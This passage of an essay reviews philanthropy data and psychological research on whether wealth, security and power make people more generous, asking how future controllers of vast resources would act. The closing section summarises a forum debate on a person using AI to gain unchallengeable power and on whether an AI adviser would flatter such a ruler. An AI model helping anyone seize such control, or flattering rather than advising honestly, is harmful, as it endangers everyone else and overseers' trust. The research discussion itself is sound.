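Bridgespan has a more hopeful explanation. Bridgespan Group's *Most Major Donors Say They Seek Social Change* (2015) found that most big donors said they wanted to change society, but only 20% of the money in their gifts of $10 million or more went to such work. That figure excludes the Gates Foundation, which would have distorted it. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Bridgespan Has Been Pushing Hard to Get Donors to Give Bigger* (2019), Bridgespan thought donors lacked practical ways to act on their wishes, since a university can easily absorb $100 million and a small charity can't. This is surely part of the explanation, but Scott has managed to fund such work, mostly by giving charities money and letting them decide how to use it, and others could have done the same.

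None of these motives weakens as a fortune grows. Ruth's arithmetic would not turn her fondness for her old college into concern for people in Mali. Security might weaken the wish for influence or approval, but it would not change gratitude or affection.

### Reich's criticism

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that large-scale philanthropy is an exercise of power. A rich person who sets up a foundation uses private wealth to shape schools, medicine or public policy. Voters can't remove him, and he has no customers to lose if he does the job badly. The foundation may outlive him by centuries. Other citizens help pay for it, because his tax savings reduce government revenue. Reich adds that the public might accept this arrangement if the money went mainly to the poor, but much of it goes to institutions that serve the well-off, such as universities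 and opera houses.

The figures for large gifts support him on that last point, but they can't settle it, because a gift to a university may pay for a poor student's degree. Of the ten top donors whose main cause was health, eight chose something narrower than "health care", such as children's medicine or dementia. Poor people need treatment in these areas too, but whether they benefit depends on who can get it.

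The main defence is that private donors can try what governments won't. A foundation can lose money on nine ideas to find a tenth that works, and wait thirty years for it, because it doesn't have to explain failures to voters as a minister does. Reich himself thinks this defence can justify foundations that behave this way. In the 1950s, for example, the heiress Katharine McCormick paid for most of the research that produced the contraceptive pill, which the American government would not fund.

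However, few foundations seem to run their work as experiments. In the survey behind OECD's *Overview*, 17% of foundations said they used randomised trials, which compare people who got help with similar people who didn't, and 34% said they analysed cost-effectiveness. Only 17% published information on how well their giving performed.

In 2025 the American government stopped most funding for its aid agency, USAID. *Bill Gates was a top 3 philanthropist last year* (Campbell, Schmitz and McDougle, 2026) found only one clear attempt to replace some of that money among the top donors' gifts, the Bezoses' pledge to UNICEF. Private donors could not have replaced all the lost aid. The OECD expected government aid worldwide to fall by 9% to 18% that year, and even the smaller cut would roughly equal everything the 506 private donors in its data spend in a year.

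Reich's criticism would apply more strongly to people who control the long-term future. Today, when a foundation neglects the poor, governments still tax and spend on their behalf. If the controllers were the only ones with resources to spend, nobody else could make up for what they overlooked.

### The donors who cross borders and species

The Gates Foundation supplied 28% of the private development money in the OECD's figures and 55% of the money for health. Only seven governments and international bodies gave more. It and the Mastercard Foundation, whose fortune came from a company's shares rather than a rich family, together supplied 63% of the private money that reached Africa from abroad. Bill Gates has traced his interest to a 1990s newspaper article about children in poor countries dying of diarrhoea. It surprised him because doctors in rich countries could easily prevent such deaths.

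Much of the foundation's money came from Buffett, who had given it $43.3 billion by 2024. He accepted that someone else could choose better than he could, which is rare among the very rich. But the rest of his fortune is to go through his family's foundations. One funds farming, clean water and work against poverty, much of it abroad. Another funds early education and social justice, and a third promotes local agriculture and worker-owned businesses. His family will decide, according to its own interests, how to spend money that could have gone to the children Gates had read about.

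Coefficient Giving, which until 2025 called itself Open Philanthropy, comes closer to impartiality than any other large funder. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It has directed more than $4 billion since 2014. Its staff choose causes by asking how many beings a problem affects, how little others are doing about it and how much difference money would make. That has led them to fund malaria prevention, campaigns to get hens out of cages, defences against pandemics and research on dangers from advanced AI. They spread the money across causes instead of giving it all to the one that looks best, partly because they are unsure how much a hen's suffering counts compared with a child's.

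Wealth was necessary for all this, since nobody on a salary can give away billions, but it doesn't seem to have produced the concern behind the giving. Larry Page and Larry Ellison are much richer than Moskovitz and have given away less than 1% of their fortunes. Tuna came to her view partly by reading the philosopher Peter Singer, who argues that distance makes no moral difference. Thousands of people with ordinary incomes have read the same arguments and pledged a tenth of their pay to effective charities. People who care about distant strangers are a small minority at every level of wealth, though the rich ones are much more conspicuous.

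Having their own wants met may lead rich people to give more, as it may have with Gates, but it doesn't seem to determine who benefits. Phil Knight's wants had presumably been met too, and he chose to give to Oregon.

### What the technology fortunes are funding

Technology donors gave $10 billion of the top donors' $22.4 billion in 2025. Bill Gates and the estate of Paul Allen gave about two-thirds of the $10 billion, and Allen's $3.1 billion will endow a fund for science and technology. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan have shifted their giving from schools and social causes towards biology, aiming to cure disease. Elon Musk gives mostly to organisations he controls, including a school in Texas. In 2026 Michael and Susan Dell pledged $750 million for a life sciences centre at the University of Texas at Austin, where Michael studied, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy.

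The largest new pool of money belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the AI company OpenAI. When the company restructured in October 2025, the foundation received a stake worth about $130 billion and said it would start by committing $25 billion to health, including cures for diseases, and to "AI resilience", which means protecting society against harm from AI systems. Unlike a stadium or a museum, both could benefit people everywhere, including people not yet born, though much depends on whether poor countries get the cures. Nobody gave up a personal fortune to create the foundation, so it is better evidence of what technology leaders think is worth funding than of their generosity.

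### What an impartial donor would choose

About 96% of people live outside the United States, so an American donor who divided his gifts equally among everyone in the world would send 96% abroad. Americans as a whole send about 5%, and the biggest donors send between 2% and roughly a fifth. Taking need into account widens the gap. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, as the happiness surveys suggest, a dollar adds 100 times as much to the well-being of someone living on $800 a year as to that of someone living on $80,000. An impartial donor would give nearly everything to the poorest until their incomes had risen a long way.

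This comparison assumes that money works about as well abroad as at home, but a donor in Oregon may find it easier to judge hospitals there than hospitals abroad. It also assumes that a gift benefits only people where the money is spent, which undercounts medical research, since a drug discovered in Oregon may eventually reach patients in Lagos. And many people believe they owe more to the college that educated them than to a stranger. They may be right, but then they are rejecting the impartiality that optimists claim controllers would come to act on.

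The right share of giving for animals depends on how much their interests count. Farmers slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, while groups that campaign for farm animals have a combined worldwide budget of a few hundred million dollars a year. The 4% of donations that Americans give to "environment and animals" also covers national parks, zoos and pet shelters. A donor who gave a chicken's suffering even a hundredth of the weight of a person's would probably want to spend far more on farm animals.

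Future people can't receive money, so donors can help them only indirectly, by funding research or preventing disasters. There is therefore no obvious share of giving to aim for, and neither Giving USA nor the Chronicle has a category for them.

If Moorhouse is right that strangers in a very rich future could mostly look after themselves, the main test of the controllers' impartiality would be how they treat animals and people not yet born. Hardly any of today's large gifts are for either group.

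## Does wealth make a person more or less generous?

Lists of large gifts can't show whether wealth makes people more or less generous, because a founder who gives away a lot, or almost nothing, may have been the same before getting rich. Researchers instead compare how richer and poorer people act when they face the same choice. They can usually offer only small choices, such as whether to share a few dollars with a stranger.

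Most of these researchers study social class, which is broader than wealth. They measure it by combining a person's income, education and occupation, or by asking people where they think they rank in society. On some of these measures, a professor ranks above a plumber with twice the savings, so research on class is only indirect evidence about wealth.

### Rude drivers and missing sweets

In *Having less, giving more* (2010), the psychologist Paul Piff and his colleagues reported four studies comparing lower-class and upper-class people. The lower-class participants gave a stranger more points in a dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to divide a sum, and thought people should give a larger share of their salaries to charity. They also trusted strangers more and were more willing to help a laboratory partner who had wasted their time by arriving late. Piff's team attributed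 these differences to stronger compassion and a stronger belief in equality. Each study had between 81 and 155 participants.

*Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012) reported seven studies. In the first, observers watched a crossroads where all drivers must stop and wait their turn. They graded 274 cars from 1 to 5 by make, age and appearance, and found that about one in eight drivers went before their turn. Drivers of the most expensive cars were four times as likely to do this as drivers of the cheapest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wealthy, motivated by greed, are more likely to cheat, study finds*.

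The top group contained only 27 cars, though, and the bottom group 26. The Journalist's Resource, a website that summarises research for reporters, reports a rate of nearly 30% for high-status cars, so the famous comparison is between about eight drivers and two. In the second study, a member of the team tried to cross the road, and 35% of 152 drivers failed to stop. Drivers of higher-status cars again behaved worse, but the top group had only 13 cars and the bottom group five.

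The other studies used questionnaires and laboratory tasks. In one, some participants compared themselves with the people at the very top of society, which made them feel low in rank, and others compared themselves with the people at the very bottom, which made them feel high. The researchers then offered everyone sweets from a jar supposedly meant for children in a nearby laboratory. Those who felt high in rank took 1.17 sweets on average, and those who felt low took 0.60.

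In another study, participants imagined hiring someone for a job that would soon disappear. They estimated the chance that they would tell the candidate the truth, and their estimates were 4.6 percentage points lower for each step higher they placed themselves on a ladder of social rank. Participants in a third study reported the total of five computerised dice rolls, knowing that a higher total improved their chance of a cash prize. The rolls always added up to 12, so anyone who reported more was cheating. Higher-ranking people overstated their totals by slightly more than lower-ranking people did.

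Piff and colleagues thought the pattern arose partly because upper-class people saw less wrong with greed. In their last study, participants who first listed three benefits of greed said they were more willing to do things such as take bribes or steal cash at work. Among these participants, lower-class people were as willing as upper-class people.

### Doubts about the small studies

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Several of Piff's results only just met this threshold. In the first driving study, each step up in car status multiplied the odds of pushing in by about 1.4, but the margin of error ran from almost no effect to a doubling of the odds.

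Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015), in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class*, cite Gregory Francis's calculation that even if the effects were real and as large as reported, seven studies of this size would all reach statistical significance only 2% of the time. Francis suspected publication bias, meaning that studies without significant results tend to go unreported.

The statistician Andrew Gelman raised a similar worry in *The problems are everywhere, once you know to look* (2016). He noticed that the paper's first three p-values were reported as just under 5%, just under 5% and just under 4%, and wondered whether there were unreported studies or whether the researchers had made choices along the way that happened to favour their hypothesis. He said he hadn't looked at the paper in detail. These doubts make eight cars against two rather thin support for a claim about human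 nature, though they don't show that rich drivers are polite.

### Tests on thousands of people

Korndörfer and colleagues analysed large representative surveys from Germany, the United States and other countries, with some analyses covering more than 30,000 people. Higher-class people were more likely to give to charity, and they gave a larger percentage of their household income. They also volunteered more and helped others more in everyday situations. In a trust game with 1,421 players, they were more trusting and more trustworthy towards strangers. The researchers did not find the negative effect that Piff's work had led them to expect in any of their eight studies.

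Their result about percentages conflicts with the well-known claim that the poor give a larger share of their income. They quote a 2007 American survey in which households with an average income of $10,531 gave 4.3% of it and those with an average of $158,388 gave 2.1%. But those figures covered only households that gave something, and poor households are less likely to give at all.

Suppose 20 of 100 poor households give 4% of their income, 60 of 100 rich households give 2%, and the rest give nothing. The poor donors give twice the share of income that the rich donors do, but the average is 0.8% across all the poor households and 1.2% across all the rich ones. Counting only donors may also explain part of the gap between the bottom and top fifths of American earners in the 2011 figures.

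Batruch, Sommet and Autin (2025) tested Piff's work more directly in *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries*. They repeated 22 studies of class with 33,536 people in the United States, France, Switzerland and India. They published their hypotheses and methods before collecting data, so they couldn't pick a convenient analysis afterwards. They also let the original researchers comment on the plans. Between 41% and 56% of the earlier findings held up, depending on the country.

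The imaginary job negotiation, which Piff's team had run with 108 people, was among the studies that failed to replicate. In the new samples, higher-class people were slightly less likely to deceive the candidate in the United States, France and India, and there was no clear difference in Switzerland. Batruch and colleagues also tested another group's claim that upper-class people cheat more for themselves while lower-class people cheat more for others, and found no sign of it in any of the four countries.

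Some unflattering findings did hold up. Higher-class people scored higher on narcissism in three of the four countries, and they also felt more entitled to special treatment in three. Lower-class people reported more compassion only in the United States, and the difference was tiny. So rich people may well think more highly of themselves than poor people do without treating others any worse.

Field evidence from the Netherlands is consistent with this. James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop ran an experiment there in which people received misdelivered envelopes and could pass them on or keep them, without knowing they were being studied. *Experimental evidence of the effect of financial incentives and detection on dishonesty* reports that the experiment found no difference in ethical behaviour between rich and poor. But the evidence is mixed. The same paper mentions a study in which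 better-off primary school children cheated more. In China, children from rich families gave away fewer stickers than poorer children, while in Britain the richer children gave more.

### How large the difference is

*Social class and prosociality* (Wu, Balliet and colleagues, 2025) is the largest summary of this research, combining 471 studies of 2.3 million people in 60 societies. "Prosociality" is the psychologists' word for helping, sharing, volunteering and similar behaviour. The paper compares the theory that poor people help more because they may need help in return with the theory that rich people help more because helping is less of a sacrifice for them.

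They found that higher-class people were slightly more prosocial, with a correlation of 0.065, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. If half of all people counted as helpful, a link this weak would mean that about 53 in every 100 people in the upper half by class were helpful, compared with about 47 in every 100 in the lower half.

The small average hides differences between kinds of helping. Wu and colleagues give some of them in the paper and others in the *Supplemental Material for Social Class and Prosociality*:

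| What the studies measured | Correlation with class or income |
|---|---|
| All studies, with class | 0.065 |
| Helping that people reported, with class | 0.104 |
| Helping that researchers observed, with class | 0.016 |
| Help through organisations, with class | 0.082 |
| Help for strangers, with class | 0.015 |
| Helping in public, with class | 0.065 |
| Helping in private, with class | 0.016 |
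| Helping in daily life, with income | 0.086 |
| Helping in the laboratory, with income | 0.008 |

The link nearly disappeared when researchers watched people instead of asking about them. Among reports, the link was about as strong when they came from parents, teachers or colleagues (0.063) as when people reported on themselves (0.075). This is evidence against the idea that better-off people simply exaggerate how much they help, unless people also tend to think too well of acquaintances who have done well in life.

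The gap between public and private helping is a bigger problem for the argument that abundance would make people generous, because donors who give to win approval may stop once they no longer need it. Batruch and colleagues tested a related idea by having people in four countries divide tickets with someone else, sometimes in private and sometimes in public. The effect of class did not differ between the two settings in any country. Wu's figure comes from many more studies, but those studies differed in many ways besides whether anyone was watching.

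Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke, in *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior* (2026), think that each of the rival theories is right in different situations. They sorted the 245 studies in Wu's collection that measured actual behaviour and objective class by whether the helper dealt directly with the person in need and whether helping cost money. Class hardly mattered when people met face to face, with a correlation of 0.02 whether or not helping cost money. When they didn't meet, the correlation was 0.08 if helping cost nothing and 0.12 if it cost money.

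The researchers' explanation is that people from poorer backgrounds grow up depending on others, which makes them more inclined to help someone in front of them. When helping costs money, their lack of it can hold them back. In a German survey that followed 8,525 people, higher-class people were more satisfied with their household income, and more satisfied people gave a larger share of it to charity. People who felt less in control of their lives, a feeling more common among the lower classes, spent slightly more time caring for others. The evidence for this second finding is weaker because the researchers measured that feeling with a single question.

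Controllers of the long-term future would mostly be giving up resources to help beings they never meet, and that is the situation in which higher-class people are most generous. But if poor people give less to distant causes because they can't afford to, the research shows only that hardship reduces giving, not that giving keeps rising after hardship ends. A surgeon may give a larger share of her income than a cleaner because she has money left at the end of the month, but more wealth wouldn't relieve a billionaire of any hardship. This fits the evidence that, among the richest Americans, the share given does not rise noticeably with wealth.

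### Does inequality make the rich meaner?

Stéphane Côté, Julian House and Robb Willer argued in 2015 that economic inequality makes people with higher incomes less generous. That would reconcile Piff's results with the others, since his American participants live in an unusually unequal rich country. It would also be a reason to worry about concentrated power, because a society could grow much richer and still receive less from its richest members if the gap between them and everyone else widened. A future in which one person, or a few, owned whole galaxies would be more unequal than any society so far.

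In 2019, Schmukle, Korndörfer and Egloff, who had analysed the large surveys, disputed the claim that inequality makes richer people less generous. Gelman had already cited the Côté paper as an example of weak statistics. Later evidence mostly supports the critics. Wu and colleagues compared 60 societies and found that the link between income and prosociality was no weaker in the more unequal ones.

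However, a country's overall inequality is a rough measure, because people notice their neighbours more than the national figures. Batruch and colleagues found that local inequality was one of several factors that changed some effects of class, usually by strengthening them. No country in these comparisons is nearly as unequal as a world with a single owner would be. Ordinary differences in inequality probably have little effect on how generous the rich are, but nobody can tell from these data whether extreme differences would.

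### Does the money cause the difference?

Higher-class people might help slightly more for reasons other than their wealth. Generous people may make friends and earn trust, and so earn more. Educated people may hear more about distant problems and also earn more. In Wu's data, helping is associated with education (0.072) at least as strongly as with income (0.061). Many of the studies could not separate such causes, as PsyPost's *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta analysis* reports, and most of their participants lived in Western countries.

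Researchers can settle whether wealth makes people more or less generous only if chance decides who is rich. If the winners of a fair draw later give more than the losers, the money must be the cause, because the two groups did not differ before the draw.

The experiment with the sweets also assigned people by chance, but it changed how high they felt they ranked in society, not how much money they had. Participants who compared themselves with the poorest people placed themselves at 6.96 on the ladder, less than one step above the 6.00 of those who compared themselves with the richest. Korndörfer and colleagues describe similar experiments, with 44 to 82 people each, in which students heard that their department or art school had high or low prestige. Those told it was low picked up more of the pens that the experimenter dropped on purpose. These experiments concern a feeling of superiority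 that lasts for minutes. Someone who has been rich for thirty years may hardly notice that feeling, or it may have shaped their whole character.

The wider evidence suggests that feeling high in rank has little effect on generosity in either direction. In the studies that measured or manipulated people's sense of their own rank, Wu and colleagues found a correlation with prosociality of 0.063, nearly the same as for income and education. In the laboratory studies alone, people who felt higher in rank helped very slightly less (−0.020). In an experiment with 958 people, Stark and colleagues varied both how much participants had and whether they depended on the person who needed help. They present the outcome as support for their view that both matter.

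Wealth might also affect generosity by changing what people see. Reed College's *The Dynamics of Compassion*, a magazine article about Piff's work, describes an experiment in which rich participants became as compassionate as poorer ones after watching a 46-second video about child poverty. Piff thinks money buys distance from other people. If he is right, the rich are still capable of concern but encounter fewer situations that prompt it.

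That is encouraging, because a video costs little to make. But it also means that the ruler's concern depends on somebody choosing to show the video and on the ruler agreeing to watch it. The beings that controllers are most likely to neglect include animals, which are hard to film in a way that moves anyone, and people not yet born, who can't be filmed at all.

Security may matter more than the size of a fortune. Stark and colleagues cite research showing that charitable giving rises more closely with permanent income than with temporary income. A woman with a secure salary can commit to a monthly donation, whereas a salesman may save the extra money from a good year for a bad one. The finding supports the claim that people need security as well as abundance before they give freely. It also means that researchers may learn less about the effects of lasting wealth from a one-off prize, even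 a large one.

Some people help others because they may need help themselves. Security weakens that motive, and someone who could never again need help would lose it. But poorer people do not help more overall, so the motive can't explain much of people's generosity.

### What small sums can show

An experiment could give $10,000 each to people chosen at random, but that sum is as small relative to $1 trillion as one cent is to $1 million. More seriously, the experiment couldn't detect the preferences that the argument from abundance relies on.

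Tom, who always gives away 4.8% of what he has, would give about $480 of a $10,000 gift. Ruth would keep the entire gift, as would a man who cared about nobody, even though she would give away 99.9% of $1 trillion. She would also keep all of a $10 million lottery prize, because she gives nothing until she has spent $1 billion on herself. Under the square-root version of her formula, she would give away only about $2,500 of the prize. A journalist who looked her up a year after the win would conclude that money had not made her kind, although under that version she would give away 82% of $1 trillion.

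Evidence from prizes of this size therefore can't confirm or refute the claim about people with planetary resources. A generous winner may be like Tom, in which case his share would never grow. The closest evidence comes from people whose fortunes are already in the billions, and they are few, mostly American and far from a random sample.

Researchers also need to ask whether people who are kind in small matters are generous in large ones. Income weakly predicts helping in daily life but barely predicts it in the laboratory, which suggests that laboratory games are a poor guide to how people use their own money. People may treat $10 from a stranger as a puzzle about fairness that has little to do with their savings, so how they split it may not show whether they would give to charity or pay for a niece's education.

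Wealth also makes some kinds of kindness easier, but not others. A driver who stops for a pedestrian gives up ten seconds, and being rich does not make those seconds worth less to him. They may be worth more if he can earn more in an hour than other people can. The argument from abundance predicts that he will give away money, which he has in excess, but it makes no prediction about whether he will stop at a crossing. Even if Piff's drivers had all behaved exactly as reported, the rude drivers in expensive cars could still be generous with their money.

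Those who control the future could pay for a billion happy lives without missing the resources. But finding out what would make those lives good, and listening to people who disagree, would take time and attention, which would still be limited.

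## Does power corrupt, and would complete security change that?

Controllers who wanted to do good would have to listen to the people they meant to help, and psychologists suspect that power makes people worse at listening. Psychologists usually define power as "asymmetric control over valued resources in social relations" (quoted in Lammers et al.). For example, a manager has power over a clerk because he can dismiss her and she can't dismiss him. Power often comes with wealth, but a low-paid prison guard has a great deal of power, and a widow living quietly on a large inheritance has little.

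The Victorian historian Lord Acton wrote that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely. If he was right, a ruler might stop caring about others before spending anything on them. Some optimists now claim almost the reverse, that rulers have behaved badly largely because they had enemies and that someone nobody could threaten would grow kinder.

### How psychologists create power

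To make people feel powerful or powerless, researchers most often ask some participants to write about a time they had power over someone, and others about a time someone had power over them. This is meant to bring back the feeling for long enough to affect the next task, a technique psychologists call priming. In *Dynamic social power modulates neural basis of math calculation*, volunteers wrote for five minutes. Then, inside a brain scanner, they looked at 24 pairs of roles, such as teacher and student, and imagined themselves in one role from each pair. The essay is still widely used. In *The impact of power on implicit attitudes toward violence*, researchers asked for about 200 words to test whether feeling powerful temporarily lowers empathy.

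Other experimenters give some volunteers real power, for example by letting one decide what another gets paid. They choose who gets it at random, but the power is slight and lasts an hour at most.

Some researchers ask people how much power they have. This measures something more lasting, but it leaves the same doubt about cause and effect as comparisons of rich and poor people.

### The letter on the forehead

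In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Galinsky, Magee and colleagues had 57 students write about either having power or lacking it, then draw a capital E on their own foreheads as fast as they could. Students could draw the E to read correctly from their own point of view or from that of someone facing them. Of those who wrote about having power, 33% drew it from their own point of view, compared with 12% of those who wrote about lacking it. The groups were small, so these percentages represent about eight people and four. In other experiments in the paper, people who remembered having power more often assumed that others knew what they knew, and they made more mistakes naming the emotions on photographed faces.

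Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the forehead test in person and ran online versions with American and British participants. Only the online Americans leaned the way Galinsky's students had. Across all the samples the odds ratio was 0.85, with a margin of error from 0.55 to 1.33, where 1 would mean that power made no difference. Galinsky's percentages give a ratio of about 3.6, or 0.28 if the two groups are swapped, and both are far outside that range. Some twenty university laboratories also ran the test with more than 2,000 students for *Many Labs 3* (2016), a joint project to repeat well-known studies, and found no clear effect.

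Other results from the essay method have held up no better. Two experiments had found that people primed with power were much better at golf and darts, with the average primed golfer beating about three-quarters of the others. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* repeated the work and concluded that power may have little or no effect on such skills. Lammers et al. defend the essays, arguing that their effect depends on how easily the memory comes. Someone who struggles to think of a time when they were in charge may finish the essay feeling less powerful than when they started. That is plausible, but a method that works only on people who easily recall having power is a weak basis for predicting what rulers will do.

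### Listening to someone in pain

In *Power, Distress, and Compassion*, Van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues (2008) paired 118 students with strangers of the same sex. Each student spent about five minutes telling the other about something that had caused them great suffering in the past five years. The students had already rated statements such as "I can get people to listen to what I say", which measured how powerful they felt in everyday relationships.

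Listeners who felt little power became more distressed and compassionate the more upset the speaker was. On a scale where 1 means the listener's feelings rose fully in step with the speaker's, the figures were 0.36 for distress and 0.31 for compassion. For listeners who felt powerful, they were −0.02 and −0.19, neither distinguishable from zero. Heart rhythm measurements suggested that the powerful listeners' bodies were actively calming them as the speaker grew more upset.

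Judges who watched the recordings rated the stories told to the powerful listeners as slightly more intense than the others. The powerful listeners also guessed how upset the speaker was about as accurately as everyone else did, but they differed in how much they wanted to get to know the speaker. Once the researchers allowed for that difference, the link between the speaker's distress and the listener's feelings disappeared.

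Van Kleef and colleagues had proposed this explanation in advance. Powerful people depend less on others, so they have less reason to invest in them. If that is right, complete security could make matters worse, because a ruler whom nobody could harm would not need other people's friendship.

The researchers measured participants' power but did not assign it, so the results may only show that self-assured people are calmer listeners. The result for distress was barely statistically significant. Participants also had no chance to help anyone, and staying calm isn't the same as refusing to help. Calm can make people better at helping, as it does for surgeons.

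*Power Changes How the Brain Responds to Others* (Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi, 2014) tested whether power affects motor resonance, the tendency of people's brains to respond to someone else's movement partly as if they were making it themselves. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head*, the researchers randomly assigned participants to write about having power, being in someone else's power, or the previous day. Participants then watched a video of a person squeezing a rubber ball while the researchers used magnetic stimulation to measure the brain's response. Those who had written about having power showed less motor resonance than those who had written about being in someone else's power.

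The student newspaper The Varsity reported in *Being richer makes us worse people study says* (2014) that the experiment involved only a few dozen people and that scientists have recommended repeating it with more. A related test, reported in *Status and Power Do Not Modulate Automatic Imitation of Intransitive Hand Movements*, measured how strongly people unintentionally copy another person's hand movements. People primed to feel powerful copied as much as people primed to feel powerless, but they reacted more slowly overall, perhaps because they paid less attention or cared less about doing well.

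Even a firm result from the rubber-ball experiment would be only weak evidence about compassion. The Varsity reports that Inzlicht believes everyone is capable of empathy and that how much they use it depends on motivation. On his view, power could weaken a ruler's empathy without destroying it.

### Taking from followers

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*, let leaders decide how much real money they and their followers would earn. Leaders could choose payments that benefited the whole group, or raise their own earnings and leave the group with less in total. In the first experiment, with 478 people, leaders took more when they had more followers and when they had more options to choose from.

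The second experiment, with 240 people, followed leaders over several rounds. Leaders who had scored as more honest beforehand took less at the start, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the game went on. Leaders with a lot of power and high testosterone took the most.

This is better evidence for Acton than any of the essay experiments, because chance decided who had more power and the leaders' choices cost other people money. It also bears on security, because the leaders took the money even though their followers could neither remove nor punish them.

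The leaders lacked abundance. A student who takes an extra $10 from three followers wants the money, but Ruth, with $1 trillion, would not bother to take it. So the experiment counts against the idea that safety alone makes people generous, but it can't show how people who are both safe and enormously rich would behave. It would be more worrying if the leaders enjoyed coming out ahead of their followers, because that pleasure would not fade as they grew richer.

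### Acting on values people already have

Other psychologists doubt that power pushes everyone the same way. They think power frees people from worrying about what others want, so they act more on the values they already have.

Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001), in *Relationship Orientation as a Moderator of the Effects of Social Power*, used a questionnaire to separate students who tend to respond to other people's needs from students who keep track of favours. They seated some in a professor's chair and others in the visitor's chair, then asked each to divide a set of tasks with another student who had not yet arrived. Among those in the professor's chair, the students who responded to needs took more of the work, and the ones who kept track of favours left more for the other student.

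In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) told people they could take up to 10 points from a shared pool, but that the pool would run out if everyone took too many. Among people primed with power, those who considered being moral an important part of their identity took about 5.5 points, while those who considered it unimportant took about 7.5.

If this view is right, power works much as wealth does in the formal models, letting Ruth and Victor each act more in character. That would also help explain why studies find an average effect of power in some samples and not in others. Power would make some people kinder and others more selfish, and the mix might differ from one sample to the next. Bendahan's honest leaders are hard for this view to explain, since their values gave way as the rounds went on.

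Power can also make people feel responsible. Tost and Johnson (2019), in *The Prosocial Side of Power*, argue that people with authority over subordinates can come to feel solidarity with them, and therefore a duty towards them. In *Less Power or Powerless?*, Handgraaf, Van Dijk and colleagues (2008) used a bargaining game in which one player offers a split of some money and the other can punish a low offer by refusing it. As the researchers reduced the damage a refusal could do, offers became less generous. But when the other player had no power at all, offers became more generous again. The researchers suggest that people stop bargaining with someone who is completely helpless and start to feel responsible for them.

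The bargaining game result is one of the more encouraging findings in the field, because everyone else might be as helpless before the controllers of the future as the powerless players were. Farmed animals are an obvious counterexample. People have complete power over them, but few feel responsible enough to stop eating them. The difference may be that the powerless players were fellow participants, whom the other players already regarded as deserving something.

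### When power-holders feel threatened

*The Essential Tension Between Leadership and Power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) reports experiments in which volunteers led groups and some were told they might lose the position. When their position was at risk, leaders with a strong desire to dominate kept useful information from the group and tried to exclude or sideline its most skilled member, who was the most likely to replace them. They didn't do this when their position was safe, or when their group was competing with another and needed the skilled member's help. Leaders who wanted respect more than control didn't do it even when their position was at risk.

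Fast and Chen (2009) found that power-holders also turn on others when they doubt their own ability. In the experiments in *When the Boss Feels Inadequate*, people who felt both powerful and incompetent were the most aggressive. For example, they chose louder bursts of noise to punish another person's wrong answers. Neither power nor a feeling of incompetence had this effect alone. When the researchers boosted participants' sense of their own worth, the extra aggression disappeared.

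Both sets of experiments are small, and I would trust neither on its own.

Together, these studies support the optimists' claim that fear makes power-holders worse, but they also show two kinds of insecurity. Complete security would remove the fear of losing one's position, which Maner and Mead induced. It would not help a ruler who suspects he is incompetent, because he could still feel inferior to cleverer people even if nobody could depose him.

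Being safe doesn't guarantee respect, either. In *The Destructive Nature of Power Without Status*, Fast, Halevy and Galinsky (2012) gave students a role that others either admired or looked down on, and let some of them choose tasks for a partner. Those with power in a role that others looked down on picked the most demeaning tasks, such as barking like a dog. A ruler whom everyone obeyed but nobody admired would be in much the same position.

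### Does secure power purify?

In 2026 Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, and a user called cousin_it debated this question on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the future of AI. They considered what would happen if one person or a few people controlled machines that made them impossible to challenge. They exchanged private drafts for about a month, revised them roughly ten times, and still disagreed when they published them.

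Herd argues that competing for power corrupts people and that holding it securely "purifies" them. He thinks the great majority of people are basically good, meaning that they wish others more good than harm, and that circumstances shape character much more than people usually suppose. Competition makes people suspicious and cruel, and in the past more power has nearly always meant fiercer competition, because a king who lost his throne might also lose his life and his family. In Herd's view, a person with absolute power and no rivals would have no use for suspicion or cruelty. Given decades or centuries to think, hear criticism and change his mind, an ordinary decent person in that position would become a better one.

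He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under such a ruler at 90% to 99%, and the chance of a very bad one at 1% to 10%. He stresses that he is very unsure of these numbers. He doesn't recommend the arrangement, but thinks it is less dangerous than giving everyone machines that could build new weapons. He would prefer that nobody build such machines until people understand them better.

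Herd uses "purifying" partly to mean that a ruler's values would become more consistent with one another. He grants that this is good only if the values are good on balance, since reflection could make a cruel ruler more thoroughly cruel. His optimism therefore depends on how many people have more goodwill than ill will, and on whether the ruler is one of them.

cousin_it answers that people have usually fared worse under rulers who were more absolute and less accountable, and that the size of the gap in power explains this better than the rulers' fears do. A ruler who needed nobody's labour would have no reason to exploit people, but he would have no reason to keep them either. He might prefer new creatures designed to please him. If he did mean well, he could force his religion or ideology on everyone, as the woman with her temples might. cousin_it adds that if several such rulers competed,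 those who spent least on ordinary people would probably win. The two also disagree about whether an honest AI adviser would correct a ruler's mistakes, which Herd expects and cousin_it doubts, because rulers have always preferred flatterers.

Complete security, as the optimists define it, rules out competition between rulers but doesn't answer the other objections. In the comments on Davidson's note on human takeovers, one reader pointed out that conquerors have often had practical reasons to be kind to some people, because they needed followers. Security removes those reasons along with the reasons to be cruel. Another reader thought that once people's physical needs are met, they mostly want other people to treat them in certain ways, so a ruler would at least want people around. The first reader replied that a ruler can want people around in order to make them cower.

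### The ruler who never asks

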